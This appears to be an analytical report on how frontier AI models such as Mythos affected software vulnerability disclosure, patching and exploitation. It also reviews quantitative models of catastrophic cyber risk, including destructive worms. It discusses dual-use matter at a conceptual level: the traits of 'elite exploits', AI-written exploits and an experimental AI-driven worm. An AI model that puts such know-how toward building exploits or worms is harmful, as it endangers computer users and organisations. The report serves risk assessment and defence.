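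Other counts also show a sharp rise. Epoch AI (2026) tracks high- and critical-severity flaws published by 21 large organisations. The monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos was about 490. The count reached about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* originally put June at more than 3.5 times the old record, but later revisions to the CVE data reduced this to just over three times. Poleg (2026) charts twenty vendors in *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors* and notes that the rise had begun by February.

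These counts can't isolate the effect of Mythos, because they include companies that weren't launch partners, such as Oracle, whose count rose from about 28 flaws a month before the launch to more than 700 a month between June and September. Epoch AI thinks part of the overall spike may come from more people looking for flaws. Glasswing's members also had other tools. Microsoft unveiled its own flaw-finding system, MDASH, in May, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026). Microsoft and Google account for about 70% of the raw increase among the 13 firms, but leaving out either one only slightly changes Mosk's estimate, which weights each firm equally.

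The count could also rise because companies started publishing more of the flaws they find themselves. Companies sometimes fix such flaws without publishing them, so a company that began giving them CVE numbers would seem to be finding more. The number of published flaws that the average Glasswing firm credited to its own team rose from about 4 a month to 32. Mosk takes this as the most direct evidence that the model found new flaws, but accepts that the counts also depend on whether firms publish what they find.

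The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. This is better evidence that firms were not just releasing old reports, which would have made the median longer.

### Did repairs keep up?

The extra work doesn't seem to have slowed these vendors down. Mosk used records from the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from outside researchers and reports them to vendors. Firms with access fixed these flaws about as quickly as before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package the operating system for users, still took a median of one day to release fixes for Glasswing firms' flaws.

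However, a flaw enters these records only after it becomes public, usually with a fix, so a growing backlog of unfixed flaws could go unnoticed. Glasswing members had verified at least 129,000 flaws by July, but Mosk's 13 firms published only roughly 9,000 between April and September. Many of the others may be in companies' internal systems, where flaws don't normally get CVE numbers, but some are probably waiting for a fix. The result also doesn't apply to volunteers, since open-source maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

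### Outside researchers looked elsewhere

Independent researchers didn't get access to Mythos, so those who searched Glasswing firms' code now had to compete with it. Mosk followed 7,237 independent researchers. After the launch, those who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than would otherwise be expected, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. Researchers were no more likely to stop reporting flaws altogether.

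If this is right, companies without Mythos also benefited, because they got more help from people. But the decline may have begun before the launch. It is also small per person, at about one fewer flaw every two years in Glasswing firms' code for each researcher who had mostly studied that code.

### A smaller share of a larger number

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. Relative to the Chinese firms, that share then fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds. The share would fall even if attackers did exactly what they had done before, so the drop alone doesn't show a large gain in security. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

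| | Flaws published | Exploited within a month | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | 1,000 | 14 | 1.4% |
| After: attackers ignore all the extra flaws | 2,800 | 14 | 0.5% |
| After: attackers also lose half the flaws they would have used | 2,800 | 7 | 0.25% |
| After: the extra flaws are as useful to attackers as the old ones | 2,800 | 39 | 1.4% |

In the second row, the share falls by 0.9 points, but customers face the same number of exploited flaws as before. Attacks fall only in the third row.

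Microsoft's monthly updates are a real example. Ullrich, who writes for the security training organisation SANS, counted 622 flaws in the July 2026 update, of which attackers had already exploited two, or 0.3%. Two exploited flaws would have been 2% of the monthly average before the launch, which was about 100. In August, one flaw out of 418 was under attack (Marinho, 2026, *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026*).

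Mosk's own count most resembles the second row. The 13 firms together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. But the data are too sparse to detect a change. Because the comparison uses the 26 non-Chinese firms, it ends in May and includes only about 13 exploited flaws from after the launch. Relative to those 26 firms, the count fell by an estimated 34% or so, with a 95% confidence interval from a 68% fall to a 38% rise.

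Attackers may also be too busy to exploit every available flaw. Public exploit code for Glasswing firms' flaws rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, but known attacks did not. Mosk points out that one would expect this if attackers can handle only a limited number of flaws and choose the most profitable. In that case, the number they exploit could stay level while defenders remove many flaws, until profitable ones become scarce.

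### Have zero-days become rarer?

The share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers were already exploiting when the flaws were published fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms and about 60% relative to the other large firms. This type of attack should decline if defenders are finding the flaws attackers want before attackers do.

But this share falls almost automatically when companies find many more flaws. Companies often learn of a zero-day because somebody notices an attack. When a company finds a flaw by scanning its own code, usually nobody has exploited it yet. More scanning therefore adds many unexploited flaws to the total, even if it prevents no zero-day attacks.

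Mosk found no significant change in the number of zero-days, which should fall if defenders are benefiting. The 13 firms have only about four a month, so even a large drop would be hard to detect in so short a time. Before the launch, attackers had also already developed most of the zero-days they used in the months after it, so any benefit should appear later, as they use up their stock and find it harder to replace. Mosk's abstract says that AI helped defenders fix flaws "before attackers exploited them", but the body of the paper says the evidence doesn't yet show that defenders pre-empted any attacks.

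### Are Chinese firms a fair comparison?

Chinese firms are a useful comparison group because none could get Mythos, but they differ from Glasswing's members in ways that matter for exploitation. Evidence that attackers have used a flaw in a Chinese firm's product typically appears 175 days after the flaw is published, compared with the day of publication for Glasswing firms. In Mosk's main period, attackers exploited only eight flaws in Chinese firms' products within three months, compared with 59 for Glasswing firms, so a few more or fewer Chinese cases could noticeably change the result.

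The timing of the result also depends on the comparison group. The fall in the exploited share is significant relative to Chinese firms after one month but not after three, and relative to the large non-Chinese firms after three months but not after one. Mosk calls the fall suggestive rather than established, which seems right.

Chinese law could distort the comparison too. It requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they can share abroad. If the government had tightened these rules in April, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and the effect of Mythos would have looked larger than it was. Mosk found no sign of this, as Chinese vendors published about 62 of their own flaws a month after the launch, up from 46 before. Researchers who moved from Glasswing code to Chinese products may have added to Chinese disclosures, which would make Mosk's estimate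 slightly too low.

A better version of the study would compare organisations that got Mythos in April with similar ones that got it in June, instead of relying on Chinese firms. Outsiders can't run this version because Anthropic hasn't published the names of the roughly 150 organisations it added in June.

### Do attackers prefer flaws that AI found?

Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, identified 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. This is close to VulnCheck's overall figure of 1.4% for the first half of the year, and he concludes that AI-found flaws aren't inherently more likely to be exploited.

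That conclusion is weaker than it looks because the two percentages measure different things. The 1.4% is the number of flaws of any age that VulnCheck first saw exploited in that half-year (495), divided by the number of CVEs published in the same period. VulnCheck (2026) reports that fewer than half of the flaws exploited in the previous year had a CVE number from that year. Of the roughly 35,000 flaws published in the first half of 2026, attackers exploited about 200, or 0.6%, within 31 days. AI-found flaws may therefore have been more likely than other new flaws to be exploited, though attackers had more than 31 days to exploit many of them. Because only 14 AI-found flaws were exploited, their true exploitation rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

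The sample is also biased because attackers won't disclose that they used AI to find a flaw, as defenders may. Garrity's list therefore can't show how often attackers use AI to find flaws.

His totals are more useful, and like Mosk's study, they show that a smaller share of published flaws is being exploited. Compared with the previous six months, published CVEs rose by 45% and exploited flaws by only 10%. The number exploited within 31 days was about the same as in 2024 and 2025. These totals cover the whole industry, but they don't independently confirm Mosk's result, because Mosk also uses VulnCheck's records. The number of flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from about 128 per half-year in 2025 to 116. That small drop may be due to chance, and Glasswing existed for less than half of the period.

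Another company's figures show no fall. Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. Its count of 43 for the third quarter of 2026 is slightly above the 2025 average of about 37 a quarter, though the two are comparable only if Rapid7 used the same definition each time. Rapid7's *Nearly Two-Thirds of Vulnerabilities Exploited in Q2 2026 Required No User Interaction* (2026) reports that newly exploited vulnerabilities "jumped from 8% to 40%" in the second quarter, but that percentage could have risen without a matching change in the number of attacks.

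### What the catalogues leave out

All these studies depend on somebody noticing an attack, working out which flaw the attacker used, and reporting it. Different catalogues therefore contain very different flaws. VulnCheck runs vulnerable computers as bait, and it saw attackers use 61 of the year's newly exploited flaws against them. CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. CISA concentrates on software that the US government uses, so it lists 72% of the known exploited flaws in Glasswing firms' products but only 6% of those in Chinese products.

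Studies based on CVEs miss some attacks. Many flaws in plugins for WordPress, a popular program for running websites, don't get a CVE number, according to Ullrich (2026) in *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)*. Stolen passwords, like the one used in the attack on Change Healthcare, don't get one either.

Catalogues also miss secret attacks, and the date they give is when people learned of an attack, which may be long after it happened. A catalogue from the years when the NSA was secretly using EternalBlue would have listed the flaw as unexploited or not at all. Glasswing firms also spot many of the attacks on their own products. If Mythos made their security teams better at this, or left them too busy to do it, the count would change even if attackers behaved the same way.

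Catalogues also count flaws rather than victims, so a flaw that let spies into one office counts the same as a flaw that criminals used against 100,000 companies. To tell whether harm fell, a researcher would need to know how many systems were still vulnerable when each attack came. Mosk has no data on this, because the study tracks fixes only until vendors or Linux distributions release them.

Anthropic recently reported CVE-2026-98432, a Linux flaw that lets an attacker take full control of some servers without logging in, and Claude wrote a working exploit for it. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a scan that found about 2.1 million servers reachable through the affected feature. The kernel's developers released a fix in mid-October, but on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the largest Linux distributors, still listed their versions as vulnerable. Hackaday hadn't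 seen mass exploitation by early November, though a researcher had noticed unknown people apparently searching for vulnerable machines.

### Ordinary attacks and rare disasters

These statistics count each flaw once, however much damage it causes. The Linux flaw counts as one disclosure and would count as one exploited flaw if somebody built a worm with it. The flaw behind EternalBlue would also count once, although it helped spread both WannaCry and NotPetya. A third of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's half-year count were in website software, mostly WordPress plugins. Attacks on such software could double or almost stop with little effect on the chance of another NotPetya.

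The absence of a disaster since April isn't much evidence either. Suppose an attack costing at least $10 billion happens on average once every ten years (an illustrative figure). The chance of none in six months is then about 95%. That chance would be 90% if AI had doubled the risk, and 98% if early access for defenders had halved it. Six months without such an attack is almost equally likely in all three cases. The same problem weakens the argument, reported by Epoch AI, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on many cyber tests and its launch led to no catastrophe.

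Mosk's study also counted the flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network without an account or any help from the victim. This count is more relevant to catastrophic risk because a worm like WannaCry needs such a flaw. The Glasswing firms had each published about five of these flaws a month before the launch, and access roughly doubled that. Some of the extra flaws might have been enough for another worm, but nobody knows how many of them attackers would have found, or how many computers have the fixes.

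## How is a test result turned into an estimate of catastrophic risk?

Very large cyberattacks are too rare for anyone to estimate their likelihood by counting past ones. Researchers instead split the risk into parts, such as how many attackers have the necessary skill and how often they try, and estimate how a more capable AI model would change each part. A test score helps with only some of these estimates. For instance, researchers can't use a model's success at building exploits to estimate how many people want to release a worm.

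### A chain of four numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 20 groups are capable of a very large attack and that each makes 0.05 attempts a year, or one every 20 years. One attempt in ten succeeds, and one success in five does enough damage to count as a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes a year is

20 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

If attacks are independent of each other, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − e^(−0.02), or about 2%. The next table shows the effect of changing the inputs one after another.

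| Change | Expected catastrophes a year | Annual chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.02 | 2% |
| AI makes ten times as many groups capable | 0.2 | 18% |
| Better defence then halves the success rate | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| Attackers respond by trying twice as often | 0.2 | 18% |

Nobody knows these four numbers precisely, and the errors compound. Suppose each number could plausibly be three times higher or lower. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the result could be about nine times higher or lower, for an annual chance of 0.2% to 16%. If all four numbers are too low by a factor of three, the annual chance is 80%.

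Better testing can only partly narrow this range. Even if we knew from a test exactly how many groups were capable, the risk estimate could still be almost seven times higher or lower, because the other three numbers would be as uncertain as before.

### The GovAI worm model

Halstead and Righetti model one type of attack, a worm that wipes, encrypts or corrupts data on a large number of machines. They think the hardest part of making one is obtaining an "elite exploit". Such an exploit needs no action by the victim, lets the attacker run code remotely with at least administrator privileges, and works on more than 10 million systems. The best-known example is EternalBlue, the stolen NSA tool used in WannaCry.

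They sort attackers into five classes by resources. For each class, they multiply the chance that its members can make such a worm by the chance that at least one of them would release it. Call the result p. The chance that at least one class attacks in a given year is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Multiplying this by the damage from a worm, which they set at $1 billion to $150 billion, gives the expected damage from the first major attack that year. They stop at the first attack because it might inspire imitators or lead defenders to improve their security, and they couldn't model either response.

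Halstead and Righetti estimated the probabilities themselves and also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). The table gives median annual estimates for a world where AI stops improving. Each cell lists Halstead and Righetti's estimate, then the experts', then the superforecasters'.

| Attacker | Can build the exploit (%) | Can build the rest of the worm (%) | At least one is willing (%) |
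|---|---|---|---|
| Lone hobbyist | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 1 | 99 / 90 / 99 |
| Lone professional | 0.1 / 0 / 0.5 | 8 / 0 / 7 | 85 / 85 / 99 |
| Ten experienced hackers | 6 / 1 / 25 | 33 / 5 / 50 | 4 / 60 / 90 |
| State with a team of 100 | 33 / 27 / 70 | 100 / 55 / 95 | 4 / 57 / 18 |
| State with a team of 1,000 | 95 / 94 / 95 | 100 / 98 / 99 | 3 / 35 / 5 |

Putting these medians into the formula puts the annual chance of a destructive worm at about 4% using Halstead and Righetti's figures, 38% using the experts' and 26% using the superforecasters'. Halstead and Righetti's calculation uses the full range of each estimate, so its results won't match these exactly, but the gap between the three groups is not just a result of using medians.

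The groups disagree most about willingness to release a worm. Most of the experts' 38% comes from their view that a leading state may well release one if it can. At that rate, leading states should have released about five since 2009, but NotPetya is the only known case of a destructive worm on that scale. The experts' figure is hard to reconcile with that record, though they may expect a more violent future.

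For teams of ten, which include criminal gangs and some terrorist groups, Halstead and Righetti's estimate is 4%, far below the superforecasters' 90%. They argue that gangs were very likely capable of such worms between 1998 and 2008 but never released one that they could expect to cause destruction on a national or global scale. The gang behind Conficker, a 2008 worm that infected about 10 million computers, never used it for a major attack because the worm had attracted too much attention. Worms also earn little money. WannaCry's bitcoin addresses received about $250,000, while North Korea recently stole up to $1.5 billion from a single cryptocurrency exchange. These are good reasons to give gangs a low estimate, but they don't apply to terrorists.

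### From an imagined test to billions of dollars

In this model, a test result affects the risk estimate through capability. Halstead and Righetti asked how the estimates would change if a study found that a frontier AI model let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers build an elite exploit in three months. They assumed the AI model had no safeguards and anyone could download it. Compared with the damage they would expect anyway, this hypothetical result raises the expected damage from the first worm by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The 90% ranges around the estimates span a factor of 10 to 100.

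The imagined study doesn't fit the model well, because the model treats everyone in a class as equally capable. In effect, either all lone professionals can make a worm or none can, whereas in the study a quarter of them can build the exploit. Survey respondents thought there were 10,000 to 100,000 such hackers, so 2,500 to 25,000 could build it. If only one in a hundred of those could write the rest of the worm, 25 to 250 people could release one. At least one of them might well be willing, so the model could greatly understate the danger from this class. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate figure for the number of attackers might have been better.

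The risk estimate also depends on how much AI would help with the rest of the worm. The experts' median estimate of the chance that a lone professional could do this part today was zero. If that chance stayed at zero, the new exploits would not help lone professionals release a worm. Halstead and Righetti think that a model good enough to build elite exploits would probably help with the other code too, since both depend on programming skill.

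Experts and superforecasters also estimated the overall risk directly, without using the formula. The median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 at 41% if the imagined result came true, about 3.5 times the estimate without it. The median superforecaster said 15%, three times the estimate without it. The imagined result also raised the expected damage from all such worms in 2026 from $15 billion to $67 billion for the median expert and from $10 billion to $33 billion for the median superforecaster.

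Halstead and Righetti find the two starting figures implausibly high, because destructive worms have cost only about $1 billion a year on average since 2009. The proportional increases may be more reliable than the dollar amounts, since someone who overestimates the damage from worms probably does so in both scenarios.

The historical average is also sensitive to how events are counted. Two major worms in about 16 years suggests a 13% annual chance, but both used an exploit from the same leak, and counting the leak as one event would halve the rate. The shared leak also shows why treating attacks as independent can mislead. One leaked exploit or newly released AI model can set off several attacks in quick succession.

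The survey was a small pilot. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters took part in July and August 2025. A second round that winter, which supplied the capability and willingness figures, had 13 superforecasters but only four experts, so one expert could shift the experts' median a lot. The researchers recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had also commented on drafts of the study. Participants had no chance to discuss their answers and revise them.

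Both rounds took place before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert expected AI to reach the imagined level in the early 2030s, and the median superforecaster expected it in about 2029 or 2030. Halstead and Righetti now think these dates were probably too late. Mythos has built an exploit that takes full control of servers running the FreeBSD operating system without any action by the victim, but too few machines run FreeBSD for the exploit to count as elite. Halstead and Righetti can't rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would meet their standard.

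If Anthropic is right that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos at building exploits, a model with that ability has been available since August. But nobody appears to have run the study of lone hackers that the estimate starts from. ExploitBench scores can't replace that study, because they measure what a model does when given a known flaw and expert preparation, not what a moderately skilled person achieves with the model in three months.

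### How much would restrictions help?

The survey also compared open release with two more cautious policies. Under one, the developer keeps control of the model and trains it to refuse requests for exploits. Under the other, four large software companies and three bug-hunting organisations get an unrestricted version four months before everyone else.

The median expert and the median superforecaster thought both policies would lower the chance of a $10 billion worm, but individual answers varied widely. Respondents expected refusals to stop mainly less skilled attackers, and some worried that a capable group would steal the model. Several doubted that four months was enough for defenders to find and fix so much, and some thought the eventual open release would cancel most of the benefit.

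Project Glasswing differs from the policy in the survey. It started with about 50 organisations instead of seven, and Anthropic didn't promise to publish the model after four months. These differences should make it more effective, but the survey can't show by how much.

### Nine models of more ordinary attacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. For each, they estimate the expected damage per year by combining four factors:

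- the number of attackers
- attempts per attacker per year
- the chance that an attempt succeeds
- the damage from each success

They break the chance of success down further using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do at each stage of a break-in. Suppose an attack must succeed at five stages, each with a 60% chance of success. The whole attack works about 8% of the time. If AI raises the chance at one stage to 90%, the attack works about 12% of the time. If AI raises all five to 90%, it works about 59% of the time. The result of a test of a single skill could therefore look unimportant even if a model that was good at every stage would make the attack much more likely to succeed.

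They first use past cases and reports on real attackers to estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. An expert in the relevant field checks these figures. Experts then look at a model's score on Cybench, the set of hacking competition exercises, or BountyBench, which resembles professional bug hunting. They estimate what each factor would be if attackers had a model that good, and give a range for each estimate.

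A Monte Carlo simulation combines the ranges. It draws a random value for each factor from its range, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible damages.

Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one of the nine attacks. They used a version of the Delphi method, in which people give estimates, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. For the other attacks, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

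The simulated experts gave probabilities similar to those of the human experts, but they were more certain and often gave much lower estimates of how much AI would increase quantities such as the number of attackers. The gap in estimated total risk widened as the test tasks got harder. If the humans were right, the models for the other eight attacks probably understate both the risk from very capable AI and the uncertainty about it. Simulated experts may also share the same mistakes, so adding more of them may improve the estimates less than consulting more people would.

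In seven of the nine risk models, expected damage was higher with the AI of the time than without AI. It rose significantly again with an AI that could reliably do every task in both tests. No single factor explained the increase, and AI didn't consistently help beginners more than experts or the reverse. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and publish them mainly so that other experts can say which ones they dispute.

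These risk models are of limited use for assessing catastrophes because they estimate average annual damage. An average of $1 billion a year could come from a thousand attacks that cost $1 million each or from a 1% chance of one that costs $100 billion, and only the second is a catastrophic risk. Cybench has also become so easy that it can't distinguish Mythos from a stronger AI model, so only harder tests could reveal a further rise in risk.

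### Bayesian networks

A developer usually has several kinds of evidence about a model, such as test scores, expert opinion and reports of real attacks, and needs a way to combine them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes using Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows from each fact to those it influences. Each fact has a table of its probabilities, which depend on any facts with arrows pointing to it. When new evidence arrives, the laws of probability determine how much every other estimate should change. Murray and colleagues built their attack models as Bayesian networks.

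In an example with invented numbers, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model can build exploits suitable for a worm. A model with this ability passes a test 90% of the time, while a model without it passes 30% of the time, perhaps because it has memorised some answers. The annual chance of a catastrophe is 5% if the model has the ability and 1% if it doesn't.

| Evidence | Chance that the model has the ability | Annual chance of a catastrophe |
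|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 20% | 1.8% |
| Fails the test | 3% | 1.1% |
| Passes the test | 43% | 2.7% |
| Passes a second, independent test | 69% | 3.8% |

If the developer had promised to add safeguards whenever the annual chance exceeded 2%, one pass would be enough to require them. The second pass raises the estimate so much only because the tests are independent. If the model passed both because the same answers had leaked, the second result would barely change the estimate. Unlike a simple count of passed tests, a network can account for this by including the leak as a common cause of both passes.

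The Berkeley paper recommends that developers' thresholds work more like this. It finds that most current thresholds don't specify how harm would occur. Magic, a company that makes AI programming tools, has one of the few thresholds with a number. It counts a model as critical if, among other criteria, the model makes finding zero-days at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker. That is easier to check than "significant" help, but it isn't a risk estimate, because making one stage of an attack ten times cheaper doesn't mean there will be ten times as many attacks.

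The paper illustrates its approach with AI-assisted phishing and doesn't propose a definitive threshold or estimate the chance of a catastrophic attack. No test of an AI model can provide figures like the 5% and 1% in the example. They would have to come from a model of attackers and damage, such as Halstead and Righetti's, and would carry that model's uncertainty. A network makes it easier to see how much the answer depends on these figures.

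### An insurer's worm scenarios

Insurers also need to know how much a very large attack might cost, since it could lead to thousands of claims at once. In 2019 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, described three versions of a fictional worm called Bashe. The worm arrives as an email attachment. When an employee opens it, the worm encrypts other computers on the company's network and sends itself to everyone in their address books. Halstead and Righetti use the three versions to check their own damage figures.

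Lloyd's scored each industry on how vulnerable it was to ransomware, then applied the scores to a database of the world's companies to estimate how many the worm would infect. It assumed the worm would reach 10% to 20% of the computers in most infected companies. Direct losses include $350 to clean each machine, but lost business is by far the largest part. Lloyd's then used a multiplier based on trade between industries to add the losses of suppliers and customers.

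| | Mildest version | Middle version | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies infected | 250,000 | 501,000 | 613,000 |
| Direct losses | $59 billion | $110 billion | $133 billion |
| Losses of suppliers and customers | $26 billion | $49 billion | $60 billion |
| Total | $85 billion | $159 billion | $193 billion |

These totals are useful because Halstead and Righetti's own extrapolations vary so much. In one, WannaCry has no kill switch and infections keep doubling every 1.2 hours. After 13 more hours, the worm has reached every vulnerable computer in the world and cost $3.9 trillion. That figure is far too high, because a worm spreads more slowly as it runs out of targets and as owners disconnect their machines.

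Halstead and Righetti also extrapolate from a Ukrainian official's claim that NotPetya destroyed 5% of the country's computers. They estimate that replacing the same share of computers worldwide would cost $25 billion, but their inputs, 100 million computers at $500 each, give $50 billion. They settle on $150 billion as a rough upper limit, largely because of the Lloyd's scenarios.

Lloyd's may have underestimated how losses spread between firms. In its scenarios, suppliers and customers lose about 45 cents for every dollar that infected companies lose. In Crosignani and colleagues' study of NotPetya, companies further down the supply chain lost about four dollars for every dollar that infected companies lost. Applying that ratio to the mildest Bashe scenario would raise its total from $85 billion to about $300 billion. This is probably too high, because the study covers only eight directly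 infected firms, and some of the lost sales went to competitors. But switching between these ratios changes the total more than switching from the mildest scenario to the worst.

Lloyd's also assumed that a worm could infect at most about 40% of a company's computers, but NotPetya infected 90% of the computers at one Ukrainian bank. Security has improved since 2017, though, and modern software can detect a machine that suddenly starts contacting hundreds of others. The Lloyd's scenarios help estimate the size of a catastrophe but not its likelihood, because Lloyd's calls them unlikely but plausible, which is too vague to use as a probability.

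### What the models leave out

Halstead and Righetti's formula leaves out any benefit AI brings to defenders. They discuss that benefit separately and conclude that new models probably raise the risk for the first two weeks to three months, while people install fixes. After that, the models could raise or lower the risk. Software makers can use AI to search new products for flaws before releasing them, so defenders might start to gain after 6 to 12 months, as these products replace older ones.

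That first period may be too short. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that owners install 90% of fixes for widely used software within three months, but they had little recent data, and owners of network appliances can take more than a year to install fixes.

A fuller model would include defenders' uptake and patching as separate links. Suppose defenders find and fix 60% of the flaws that attackers would have used, and 80% of systems install the fixes in time. Attackers would then lose 48% of their opportunities (0.6 × 0.8), which is close to the halving of the success rate in the first example. If only 30% of systems installed the fixes in time, attackers would lose 18%. These percentages are invented, but researchers could measure the real ones more easily than they could measure an attacker's willingness.

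How attackers adapt is harder to model. When defences improve, attackers could switch to another kind of attack, and this would look like a success for defenders in a model that covers only the first kind. The nine models cover more kinds of attack, but adding up their separate estimates still wouldn't show attackers switching between them.

Destructive worms may not need an elite exploit. Halstead and Righetti's reviewers suggested that an attacker could combine several weaker exploits, or use a worm that changes its own code to get past defences. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental AI-driven worm that spread through an isolated test network by using common, known weaknesses. The researchers had put those weaknesses there, so the result doesn't show how far such a worm would spread in a real company. But it suggests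 that a developer who tested only for elite exploits could miss a route to a large attack.

The worm model also excludes attacks like the one on Change Healthcare, which began with a stolen password and involved no worm. The nine models can include such a break-in, because ATT&CK lists stolen passwords as one way of getting in. But if the harm comes from an industry's dependence on one company, the damage estimate has to reflect that dependence, which a test of the AI model can't measure.

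### Checking the estimates against events

Waiting for catastrophes is a very slow way to check these models. Suppose one model puts the annual chance at 2% and another at 18%, as in the first example. The evidence would favour the lower estimate by ten to one only after about 13 years without a catastrophe. By then, AI and software would have changed so much that neither estimate would still apply.

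The survey's main forecasts may never be checked against events, because they describe what would happen in 2026 if a particular study had produced a particular result at the end of 2025, and it didn't. Even if it had, a year without a $10 billion worm would have been weak evidence about the forecasts' accuracy. On the median expert's figures, such a year was 59% likely with the imagined AI and about 88% likely without it.

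Researchers can check individual links much sooner. Ransomware attacks are common enough that researchers could compare forecasts of attempts, success rates and losses with new data every year. A trial that gave moderately skilled hackers a current AI model for three months would replace the central imagined result in the worm model with a real one. The participants would need to work in isolation on software whose makers had agreed to fix any flaws they found.

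The exploits that attackers use are another source of evidence. Halstead and Righetti used Claude Opus 4.8 to sort a Google list of zero-days found in real attacks. The model counted about four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and about five in 2025 alone. They call this analysis preliminary. The rise came before Mythos. The known developers of these exploits were the United States and its allies, commercial spyware companies and one prize-winning researcher. If ordinary criminals started using elite exploits, that would be strong evidence that the barrier had fallen.

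A sharp fall in exploit prices would be a reason to raise the estimate of how many attackers are capable, even before one of them releases a worm. Brokers pay roughly $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, and Halstead and Righetti argue that prices would collapse if thousands of lone hackers could make one. The signal is imperfect, because many sales are secret and prices would also fall if the usual buyers began making their own exploits with AI.
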